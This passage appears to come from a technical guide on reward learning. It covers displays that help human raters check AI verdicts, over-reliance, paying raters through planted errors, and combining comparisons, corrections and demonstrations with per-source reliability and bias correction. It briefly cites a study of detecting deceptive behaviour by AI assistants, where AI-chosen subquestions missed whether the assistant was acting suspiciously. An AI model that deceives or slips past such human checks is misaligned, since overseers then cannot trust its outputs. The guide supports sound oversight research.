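Other displays had weaker effects. A verdict with a confidence score caused over-reliance, but a verdict on its own did not cause a statistically significant loss. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference. A one-turn debate, in which raters saw one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate, did not help either. Accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from no help. The debate did not mislead raters when the system's own verdict was wrong, but it also did not help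 them when the verdict was right, so they may have ignored it. This is weak evidence against debate in general, because the debate contained twice as much text as any other display and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

The best display also depends on how often the AI system is right. Let a be its accuracy on the items that people see. A display changes the raters' accuracy by

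a × (change when the system is right) + (1 − a) × (change when it is wrong)

With the figures above, evidence adds 8.0 points when the system is right and 2.5 when it is wrong. The fuller display adds about 15 points when the system is right and subtracts about 16.5 when it is wrong. If these effects stayed the same on other items, the fuller display would be better once the system was right about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays did better than evidence on sentences where the system was more confident. But the system alone was more accurate than assisted people on those sentences, so there was little reason to send them to human raters.

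### What changed as raters gained experience

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice at checking facts. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 hard ones, up from 67.3%.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these practised raters. The fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. The table shows overall accuracy on the 280 sentences when practised raters decided each one by majority vote.

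| Display for practised raters | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Everything except confidence | 89.3% |
| Everything | 88.9% |

Practice may also explain part of the earlier improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment behind the 91.3% was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unassisted labels behind the 89.3% came from the first wave. Since practised people reached 90.3% without help, practice alone could account for about half of the two-point gain. The first comparison of displays is stronger evidence that the quotations helped less experienced raters, because it tested all the displays in the same period with separate groups of people.

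### Results on other tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar gains on questions about science, long documents, facts and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The AI system, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority vote of human raters. Routing raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain that could be due to chance. People were right and the AI system wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the system's confidence did not show which items these were.

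On 122 low-confidence items, the researchers also showed raters the system's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the system's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the system's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but unlike raters who saw the fuller displays in the fact-checking study, these raters did no worse than unassisted ones. They did tend to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

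In another method, the system split each item into smaller questions and gave people the ones it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories but did not change on tests for deceptive behaviour. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the system produced questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Raters who answer only the questions an AI system selects can't make up for an important question it leaves out.

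The study's raters were members of the public, so experts might have added more. Some researchers who left Google DeepMind to continue this work at a nonprofit expect that for many years people will still have useful strengths that AI lacks, according to their announcement, *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*.

Results from legal work are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help for people reviewing court cases in which the defendant had not responded. The AI system was more accurate than unassisted people on every legal requirement, but people working with it did better than the system alone on most requirements. They caught most of the system's mistakes, and they gained more from adopting its correct recommendations than they lost from following wrong ones.

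### Paying people to check a reliable AI system

AI help works only if raters keep checking it. When raters are shown an AI verdict that is nearly always right, they can save time by accepting it without checking. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They still gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement.

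Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the resulting problem the human–AI contracting paradox. As Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains, the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more it can cost to motivate people to oversee it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put this into a general model. The AI system's suggestion is wrong with probability p. The rater chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which has a cost c(e) in time and attention, and catches an AI error with probability q(e). A rater who makes no effort just submits the suggestion. The label is therefore correct with probability

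1 − p(1 − q(e))

Suppose the developer pays R for each correct label. The rater then chooses the effort that maximises

R × (1 − p + p × q(e)) − c(e)

Effort affects expected pay only through the term p × q(e), which is small when the AI system is rarely wrong. In the simple case where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the best effort is e = Rp, so keeping effort at 0.5 requires a reward of R = 0.5/p.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct label | Expected pay per item |
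|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 5% | 10 | 9.75 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 |

The effort itself costs the rater only 0.125 per item on the same scale. Nearly all the money in the last row pays for labels that the AI system would have got right anyway. Checking a random tenth of the labels and paying only for those doesn't solve the problem, because the reward per checked label then has to be ten times as large.

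Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct labels and raters care only about their average earnings, expected pay must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. Their second result covers any payment rule that depends only on which labels are correct, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and for agreement with other raters. The necessary pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but for the same kind of rater the proven lower bound grows much more slowly, in proportion to log(1/p). This bound only triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, so the theorem doesn't rule out a well-designed bonus that is affordable at realistic error rates.

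Their remedy is to plant errors. On a random share ρ of items, the rater sees a wrong AI suggestion to which the developer already knows the right answer. A rater who corrects it receives a bonus b. The rater knows that some suggestions are planted but not which ones, and chooses the effort at which

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

where μ(b) is the value of the bonus to the rater, and q′ and c′ are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. The AI system's error rate p does not appear. In the simple case with μ(b) = b, effort is e = ρb, so planting errors in 5% of items and paying a bonus of 10 keeps effort at 0.5. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per item, however accurate the AI system becomes.

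Under the same assumptions, paying raters a bonus for each real AI error they caught would cost no more on average. But at an error rate of 1%, the developer would have to check about 100 items to find one such error, whereas it knows the planted errors in advance.

Developers can plant errors by altering a correct suggestion or by reusing a past AI error that people have corrected. Altered suggestions are easy to produce in large numbers but may look unnatural. Past errors are harder to recognise as planted, but the supply is limited. The choice also affects how well planted errors represent real ones. For example, the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT were more severe on average and harder for people to catch than the bugs people had found in ChatGPT's own code.

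There is not yet good evidence that planted errors make people work harder. Yin and colleagues estimate that their full method, which also chooses which items to label, can save 70–80% of the budget for some statistical tasks. But their experiments used simulated raters, programmed to respond to pay exactly as the model assumes.

Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being right at least 80% of the time. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI system got wrong. It did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the system's reasoning and verdict, even though the system was wrong on about 40% of the sentences and careful checking should have helped them earn the bonus. Some raters may have believed the system's wrong explanations, and paying for effort does little to correct that.

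### Choosing and revising the display

A developer can treat the display as something to test on the actual raters and items, and to test again as either changes:

1. **Prepare a pilot set.** Take a few hundred of the items that routing would send to people, and obtain gold labels from experts who have not seen the AI system's output. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) examines what happens when labels influenced by a model's suggestions become the standard for judging that model. Such labels may repeat the model's errors and so hide them.
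2. **Test several displays at once.** Assign raters at random to no help, evidence alone, or evidence with a critique or verdict. Run all the groups in the same week so that none has more practice. Detecting a five-point difference when raters are right about 70% of the time takes at least 1,250 judgements per display.
3. **Separate the results.** Compare each display with no help, first on items where the AI system is right and then on items where it is wrong. A display that helps on the first group and harms on the second is risky even if the average improves, because people are there to catch the system's errors.
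4. **Start with the least leading display that works.** If evidence alone raises accuracy, leave out the verdict. If raters do need the verdict or critique, show it only after they have recorded a first judgement. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this to keep people's first judgements independent, and the model still pointed out examples that people had missed. Recording both judgements also shows how often the AI system changed a right answer to a wrong one. Most of the studies in a review of reliance on AI, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), used a step-by-step design of this kind.
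5. **Plant some errors.** Mix a small share of known AI errors into the ordinary work, pay a bonus for catching them, and tell raters that the scheme exists. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used planted errors to measure over-reliance in writing tasks. If the catch rate falls over time, raters have probably stopped checking. Keep the planted suggestions out of the training data.
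6. **Keep a group without help.** Give a random tenth of the routed items to raters who see no AI output. Compare their accuracy with that of assisted raters every few weeks and whenever the AI system changes. If the assisted raters are no longer more accurate, simplify the display or remove it.

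## Training one reward model on several kinds of feedback

After routing and rater assistance, a developer may have AI comparisons for most items, human verdicts on the doubtful ones and a few hundred corrections. One reward model can learn from all of them if each kind has a formula linking it to the model's scores.

### Every label as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply a formula that covers most kinds of feedback. They treat each label as a choice from a set of options, where better options are more likely but not certain:

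P(choosing c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)), summed over every option c′

Here r(c) is the score of the output that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the labeller picks the best option. The choice is random at β = 0, and the labeller almost never errs when β is very high. Jeon and colleagues wrote about robots, whose outputs are movements, but the formula works the same way for written answers.

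To use it, a developer has to decide what the options were. In a comparison, they are the two answers. A flaw verdict has an implicit second option, because people tend to reward and punish a system relative to what they expected of it. A rater who rejects answer A in the Moon example has in effect preferred an answer of the expected standard. The table also includes demonstrations, which are answers a person writes from scratch.

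| Feedback | Options | Probability of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw verdict: "A is flawed" | A, or an answer of the expected standard | σ(β(r(expected) − r(A))) |
| Comparison: "B is better than A" | B or A | σ(β(r(B) − r(A))) |
| Correction of A | The corrected version or the original | σ(β(r(corrected) − r(A))) |
| Demonstration y | Every possible answer | exp(βr(y)) / Σ exp(βr(y′)) |

The top three rows use the Bradley–Terry formula with β added. For verdicts, r(expected) is the pass mark, which the developer can set or let the model learn.

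If the labels are independent once the scores are known, their probabilities multiply and their losses add up:

joint loss = −Σ log P(label i), using the β of whoever gave label i

Suppose the reward model scores B at 2 and A at 0, the pass mark is 1 and β is 1 throughout. The model then gives a probability of 0.73 to the verdict against A, and 0.88 to both a comparison that favours B and a correction that turns A into B. A demonstration of B has a probability of 0.71 if the only other possible answers are three that score 0. The four losses, in the same order, are 0.31, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.34, which add up to a joint loss of 0.91. Training adjusts the scores to lower this total.

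Real labels are often not independent. A rater who mistakenly believes that Collins walked on the Moon may reject B, prefer A to B, and change Aldrin's name to Collins's. The joint loss then counts one mistake three times.

Written critiques are harder to fit into the formula. Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction as the set of all outputs that comply with it, but nobody can list every answer that complies with "don't put Collins on the surface". In practice, developers first turn critiques into verdicts or revised answers.

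### Giving each source its own reliability

Human and AI labels usually differ in reliability, so they need different values of β. Suppose one answer is truly one point better than another, and an expert picks it 90% of the time while an AI labeller picks it 60% of the time. The table shows the gap between the two answers' scores that a reward model learns from many such labels.

| | Expert | AI labeller |
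|---|---|---|
| Value of β that fits the labels | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Gap learned if both share β = 1 | 2.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Gap learned if each has its own β | 1 point | 1 point |

If experts labelled the medical questions and the AI labeller labelled the history questions, a shared β would make a medical error reduce the policy's reward by more than five times as much as an equally serious history error.

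A shared β also gives the wrong result when sources disagree. Suppose the expert prefers B and two independent AI labels favour A. With a shared β of 1, the best fit puts A ahead by 0.7 points because two of the three labels favour it. With a separate β for each source, B leads by 0.6 points.

Repeating human labels in the training data, as RLTHF does, gives them more weight but doesn't solve the problem of reward scale. With four copies of every expert label, the better answer still wins 90% of the time, so the reward gap learned from those labels is still 2.2 points.

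Estimating β takes care because it always appears multiplied by a difference in scores. If an AI labeller's choices split almost evenly on history questions, the labeller may be unreliable or the answers may be equally good. To tell which, a developer needs gold labels or items that several sources have labelled. The 2025 paper *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* instead estimates the noise and the reward together. Its joint loss is not generally convex, so training may settle on a poor solution.

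A developer who is unsure of β should choose a lower value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. If a rater picks the answer that is one point worse, the loss at the true scores is 1.3 with β = 1 but 5.0 with β = 5. The higher loss pushes the model much harder to change correct scores to fit the mistake.

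Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people on a small navigation task. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

The formula assumes that most mistakes occur on close pairs, but a careless click can reverse an obvious one. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly reversing 16% of the training labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a standard reward model with 86 million parameters. Halving the gap in a model with 2 billion parameters required reversing 33%. Accuracy did not track this decline, so a developer who watched only accuracy could miss it. Reversing half the labels removed all their information about quality, but the scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length.

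### Why reliability cannot fix bias

β describes how often a labeller errs, but not in which direction. Suppose B is truly one point better than A, but A is longer and the AI labeller treats the extra length as worth two points. It then chooses A with probability σ(β(2 − 1)), which is 60% at β = 0.4 and 95% at β = 3. At every positive β, most of the labels favour the wrong answer. Lowering β in training makes these labels count for less, but they still push the scores in the wrong direction.

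Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with several biases. Fitting β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extremes, though it often did much worse than a method that knew the exact bias. It did not help when they were too optimistic about what would happen.

A developer who knows what the bias is can add a term for it. For a labeller with a taste for length, the probability of preferring B becomes

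σ(β(r(B) − r(A)) + b(length of B − length of A))

where b is the strength of that taste. Training fits b along with the scores, and the developer then discards the length term and uses only r. This works only if less biased labels, usually from people, cover similar pairs. Otherwise nothing in the data shows whether the labeller likes length for its own sake or the longer answers really are better.

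Another option is to train a separate reward model on each source and average their scores. This is simple, but it reduces the bias without removing it. If the human-trained model scores B one point above A and the AI-trained model scores A one point above B, the average is a tie. The scores also need a common scale, or the model with larger gaps between its scores will dominate the average.

A third approach uses human labels to estimate the AI labeller's bias and subtract it, without needing to know the cause. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels doesn't generally remove the bias. They have the AI labeller judge the human-labelled pairs too, and use the loss

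L(AI labels, all AI-labelled pairs) − [L(AI labels, checked pairs) − L(human labels, checked pairs)]

Each L is an average, and the checked pairs have both human and AI labels. Suppose the AI labeller picks the longer, false answer in 73% of one group of pairs. In the checked pairs from this group, the labeller picks it 75% of the time and people pick it 21% of the time. The correction subtracts the 54-point difference from 73%, so the reward model learns a probability of 19%. When people and the labeller agree on a checked pair, their labels cancel out, so if they agree on most pairs, a modest human sample can give a fairly precise correction.

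The checked pairs must represent the rest of the data. Xia and colleagues reweight these pairs when the answers in them come from a different model from the rest. A random sample of the AI-labelled pairs needs no reweighting, but the items that routing sends to people would make the AI labeller look less accurate than it is. The correction can also be unstable, because a flexible model can keep lowering the corrected loss by pushing the scores of a few disputed pairs further apart. To prevent this, the developer should limit the scores or stop training early.

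In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, policies trained with this method performed almost as well as those trained entirely on human labels. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and reports results that match or exceed training on human labels alone. Both papers use versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The same correction can be applied to a reward model's loss, but these experiments don't test that.

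Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, did test reward models. Their method learns how much weight each training example should have:

1. Start with equal weights and train the reward model for a while.
2. Measure its loss on a small set of trusted labels.
3. Calculate how a slight change in each example's weight would have changed that loss.
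4. Raise the weights that would have lowered the loss, reduce those that would have raised it, and repeat.

The weight can also be a function of the example's content, so that it applies to new data. One study used about 155,000 human comparisons from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs. With learned weights, a mixture of human and AI labels gave better reward models than human labels alone or a mixture with equal weights. On the human data alone, learned weights cut the loss on science, mathematics and coding questions by 15%, to 0.578.

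The weights cannot be negative, so they can't reverse a wrong label. But they can reduce the influence of one type of label, such as those where a much longer answer won, whereas β applies equally to all labels from a source. The main expense is the trusted set, which had 3,000 examples in one test and 6,796 in another.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulated control tasks

Most experiments that combine several kinds of feedback use control tasks, such as making a simulated robot run, and a program generates the feedback from a known reward. Researchers can then check the learned reward against the known one. But these experiments don't show how real people's mistakes would affect the results, or whether the results hold for language models.

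Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran the broadest comparison, with six kinds of feedback in ten environments. Six environments were walking, running or swimming robots, one was a robot arm and three were driving tasks. The feedback consisted of:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
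- comparisons between two such groups

A description is closer to a general rule than to a label on one output. For the Moon question, a description might be "answers that say Collins was on the surface are bad".

The researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback, then trained a policy against each model. Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally gave the best policies, although demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. The best policies were as good as an expert trained on the true reward in three environments, but much worse in others.

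The program calculated descriptions from the true rewards, which gave them an advantage they would not have in practice. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people is difficult. The test also used the same number of examples of each kind of feedback, although a person would need far longer to give 10,000 demonstrations than 10,000 comparisons.

As noise in the feedback increased, reward models trained on descriptions deteriorated least in two of the running and walking tasks, while those trained on ratings and comparisons deteriorated more. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policy, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise discouraged the model from relying on tiny differences between similar examples.

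A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed. With a humanoid robot, policies came close to the expert's performance even though their reward models correlated only weakly with the true reward. With the four-legged "Ant", the correlation was high, but the policies fell short of the expert's performance.

Metz and colleagues then combined the six reward models by averaging their scores, either equally or with more weight on the less uncertain scores. For one running robot, "HalfCheetah", the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. For "Walker2d", it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a few well-chosen kinds works better than combining all six.

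### What each kind leaves undetermined

Averaging combines the reward models only after each has extrapolated to cover the gaps in its own data. Joint training can instead use one kind of feedback to fill the gaps left by another. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single model that learns a score and its uncertainty for each situation. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood. For ratings, the model learns cut-off points between the grades, so the distance from 1 to 2 need not equal the distance from 3 to 4. *MAVRL* also uses stops as feedback, where a person halts the system because it is doing badly.

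In small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square towards a goal, each kind left a different gap:

| Feedback | What it settles | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Rewards along the expert's route | Rewards almost everywhere else |
| Comparisons | Broad differences across the grid | Whether a square is valuable in itself or just on the way to the goal |
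| Ratings | Where the goal is | Rewards in the surrounding area |
| Stops | Which areas to avoid | What to do instead |

The next table shows the trained policies' performance on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 roughly matches the best policy the researchers could train on the true reward.

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | All four, trained jointly | Separate models, averaged |
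|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 54.9 |
| Grid with few rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 95.3 | 47.3 |
| Lunar lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 93.5 | 59.9 |

Joint training beat averaging in all four environments, which is good evidence that the way a developer combines feedback matters. It matters because separately trained models can put the same reward on different scales. But for the lunar lander, adding other feedback to the demonstrations made the policy worse.

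The joint model also had more data than the models trained on one kind of feedback, because it received all of their data combined. When Baur and colleagues gave every model the same total number of examples, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the more complex control tasks. In the grid worlds, though, using only one informative kind was often better than dividing the examples among several.

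Baur and colleagues point out that their method needs no hand-set weights for the different kinds of feedback. It still needs values for reliability, which have a similar effect, so they tested the effect of getting these wrong. On two grids, they made the comparisons noisier than the model assumed. The joint model kept at least 90% of its performance, while a model trained only on comparisons kept 79% on one grid and 25% on the other. The joint model did about as well with faulty ratings and stops. But when the demonstrations were noisier than it assumed, it kept only 38% of its performance on one grid and 50% on the other. A developer with limited time for calibration should therefore start with the demonstrations.

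### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

Demonstrations are powerful because each one implies that the chosen behaviour beats every alternative. But this also makes their likelihood hard to compute, because no program can add up the scores of every possible answer to a question. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, replace this sum with a ranking of outputs that already exist. In their method, LEOPARD, a good demonstration ranks above everything the policy has produced so far, and a demonstration of what not to do ranks below all of it.

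The probability for each item in the ranking is

exp(βr(item)) / [exp(βr(item)) + Σ exp(βr(lower-ranked item))]

For the Moon question, a person's answer would rank above every answer the policy has written, including A. The sum then has one term for each stored answer. Each source can have its own β, and the loss still adds up over demonstrations and comparisons.

Ranking a demonstration above the policy's output is wrong if the output is just as good, which becomes more likely as the policy improves. Brown and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when ranking the policy's behaviour above bad demonstrations. In one environment the policy often behaved just as badly, so they stopped ranking it above the demonstrations.

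In tests with simulated feedback, LEOPARD clearly beat two existing methods on all four control tasks. One of these methods was the common two-stage recipe of training on demonstrations first and comparisons second. LEOPARD uses all the feedback throughout training, so the reward model is less likely to forget what it learned from the demonstrations. It also used rankings among the demonstrations, which the other methods could not use, so some of its advantage may come from this extra information.

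No mixture of feedback was best on all four tasks. With the total amount of feedback held roughly constant, good demonstrations alone did best on two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons did best on another, and a mixture of all the types of feedback did best on the last. Brown and colleagues describe these results as noisy, but demonstrations with comparisons did consistently well.

How much a reward model learns from each kind of feedback also depends on how much feedback it already has. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how far each kind narrows the range of possible rewards in simple tasks. Demonstrations narrowed it most when there were only five examples, but comparisons narrowed it most when examples were unlimited, because they can rank any two behaviours, including ones no expert would demonstrate.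 In simulations, Jeon and colleagues also found demonstrations more useful early in training and comparisons more useful later.

This order can reverse when people make many mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were then more informative than demonstrations, even if β was the same for both. An unreliable demonstrator can go wrong in many ways, while a comparison has only two options, and the system can choose an informative pair. Someone who writes poor answers about orbital mechanics may therefore still be useful for judging which of two answers is better.

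### Matching the kind of feedback to the question

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, tested a mixture on language models. Their method, DAIF, chooses the kind of feedback for each question by how uncertain the policy is:

1. The policy, Vicuna-7B, answers 30,000 prompts for question answering, dialogue and summarisation.
2. The developer ranks the prompts by the perplexity of the answers, a measure of how unsure the model was of its own words, and divides them into three equal groups.
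3. For the least uncertain group, GPT-3.5 writes a critique and the policy revises its answer to follow it.
4. For the middle group, GPT-3.5 corrects the answer itself.
5. For the most uncertain group, the policy writes two answers and GPT-3.5 picks the better one.
6. Every result becomes a comparison, with a revised or corrected answer always counting as better than the original.

This assignment is based on information gain, which Yu and colleagues define as the policy's uncertainty about which of two answers is better, minus the uncertainty an ideal policy would have. If the policy gives the two answers equal probability, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the ideal policy favours one answer by 90% to 10%, its uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If the policy already favours the better answer by 90% to 10% and the ideal policy favours it by 95% to 5%, the gain is only 0.18 bits.

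On 500 trial prompts, critiques had a slightly higher gain than the other kinds of feedback when the policy was fairly certain. In these cases, the policy generated both the original and the revision and assigned them similar probabilities. Corrections had the highest gain in the group with middling uncertainty. Comparisons had the highest gain in the most uncertain group, probably because the policy's two answers differed more.

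GPT-4 then scored the trained policies from 1 to 5. One set of policies trained against a reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the other used DPO:

| Feedback | Reward model and PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques only | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Corrections only | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| Comparisons only | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| A random kind for each prompt | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| All three kinds for every prompt | 3.56 | 3.59 |
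| Kind matched to uncertainty (DAIF) | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Assigning kinds of feedback at random did worse than using comparisons alone, and collecting all three kinds for every prompt did worse still, despite tripling the amount of feedback. Six researchers also compared the DAIF policies with those trained only on comparisons, on 300 prompts. With PPO, they preferred DAIF 34% of the time and the comparison-only policy 18%, and with DPO, they preferred DAIF 51% of the time and the comparison-only policy 19%, with the rest ties.

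The evidence that DAIF's gain comes from matching the kind of feedback to uncertainty is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. Yu and colleagues tried all six ways of assigning the three kinds of feedback to the three uncertainty groups, and scored the resulting policies with OpenAssist, an open reward model. With PPO, DAIF's assignment scored 0.836. The runner-up used comparisons for the least uncertain group, critiques for the middle and corrections for the most uncertain. It gave every group a different kind of feedback from the one the theory recommends, but still scored 0.804, compared with 0.731 for comparisons alone. OpenAssist had also supplied the rewards for the information-gain calculation, so DAIF's lead on this measure may partly reflect using the same model for the calculation and the scoring.

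These results also depend on the abilities of older models. None of the training feedback came from people, and a current model would probably write better critiques than GPT-3.5 and follow them better than Vicuna-7B. That could change which kind of feedback works best for which questions. A developer who wants to use DAIF should test several ways of assigning kinds of feedback to questions on a small part of the data, with comparisons alone as a baseline.

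## Dividing a fixed budget: a worked example

A developer training one reward model on several kinds of feedback must decide how much of each kind to buy. Labels differ in price and accuracy, so comparing them requires a common unit.

### How much a yes-or-no label is worth

Suppose a rater has to say whether a sentence is true, and true and false sentences are equally common. Before the rater answers, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If the rater errs with probability ε in either direction, the uncertainty that remains after the answer is

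H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The label has therefore supplied 1 − H(ε) bits of information.

| Error rate | Uncertainty left | Information in the label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 12% | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0% | 0 | 1 bit |

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters erred about 25% of the time and the AI system about 12%, so one AI label carried about as much information as 2.5 human labels. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated for a different task ($0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label), a dollar would buy 0.28 bits of information from people and 7.8 bits from the AI system.

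Human labels are worth their price on some items, though these averages don't show it. On the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, it erred 39.5% of the time, so its label supplied only 0.03 bits. A majority vote of people who had seen the evidence supplied 0.38 bits, about 12 times as much.

Finer labels can supply more than one bit. Separate verdicts on the three sentences of the Moon answer could supply up to three bits, but the real figure is lower because most sentences in most answers are true, which makes the verdicts easier to predict.

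### What repeated labels add

A developer can also buy several opinions on the same item. Two raters who each err 25% of the time supply 0.33 bits together, slightly less than twice 0.19, because they partly tell the developer the same thing. Even this figure assumes that their errors are independent. Under that assumption, a majority of five such raters would be right with probability

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ = 0.90

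Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and the majority was right only 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to the paper's appendix). If raters' errors were independent, a majority of three would have been right 84.4% of the time. Some sentences mislead most people, and a majority vote doesn't correct those errors. Before paying for five ratings per item, a developer should check on a small set of gold labels how much the last two improve accuracy.

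Collecting several people's opinions on the same question is more useful on a finer scale, provided the developer combines them well. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowdworkers from Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used answers from up to 20 of these people to predict the spread of answers among the other 19, either by simple averaging or with a trained model. When answers were reduced to yes or no, the trained model needed only slightly fewer people than averaging did. It needed 44% fewer on a five-point scale and 54% fewer on the full scale.

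This is because averaging wastes detail. When it is used to estimate how many people would answer 3 or less, it counts only the people in the sample who did, so whether the others answered 4 or 11 makes no difference. The study predicted opinions, which have no right answer, so its savings are more likely to apply to ratings of helpfulness than to checks for factual errors.

### Choosing between true answers and preferences

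Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, treat the division of a budget as an optimisation problem. Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), estimates a statistic, such as how strongly hedging words like "maybe" go with politeness in online requests. Two AI models have already guessed the politeness of every request, and these guesses count as free. For each request, the developer can then buy nothing more, or one of the following:

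- a preference, which shows which guess is closer to the truth, at a price of 1
- the true answer, at a higher price ρ, which also settles which guess is closer

Each step up in price keeps everything from the step below, a pattern that statisticians call monotone missing data. Established methods can correct for the missing answers if the developer knows how likely each one was to be missing. PCAL meets this condition by buying labels at random with probabilities that it sets itself:

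1. Start with a batch of items that have true answers, and use it to estimate how much the true answers, preferences and guesses each reveal about the statistic.
2. Learn a rule that gives each item a probability α₁ of getting a true answer and α₂ of getting only a preference. The rule can use the item's features and the two guesses. The best rule minimises the variance of the final estimate while keeping the average of ρα₁ + α₂ within the budget per item.
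3. Buy labels according to these probabilities.
4. Estimate the statistic from the true answers, giving each a weight of 1/α₁ so that types of item that seldom get one still count in full. Use the preferences and guesses to reduce the remaining noise.

Dong and colleagues prove that some true answers are indispensable. As their share approaches zero, the variance grows without limit, unless a preference reveals everything that the true answer would. They also give a condition for buying preferences when the rule treats all items alike. The best mixture includes some preferences if

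ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

Here e₁ is the information about the statistic in the true answer, e₂ is the information in the preference and the guesses together, and e₃ is the information in the guesses alone. If these are 10, 5 and 2, the right-hand side is 8/3, so preferences are worth buying once a true answer costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a preference. The condition compares information with price, as bits per dollar does, but it counts only the information a label adds to the guesses the developer already has.

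In large samples, PCAL's variance is guaranteed to be no higher than if the developer had spent the whole budget on true answers to random items, apart from a small error in learning the rule. This holds even if the models that fill in the missing information are poor.

In simulations and on a dataset of 5,512 online requests, PCAL gave narrower confidence intervals than two methods that bought only true answers. The intervals still contained the correct value about 90% of the time, as intended. A rule that varied by item did better than one that treated all items alike.

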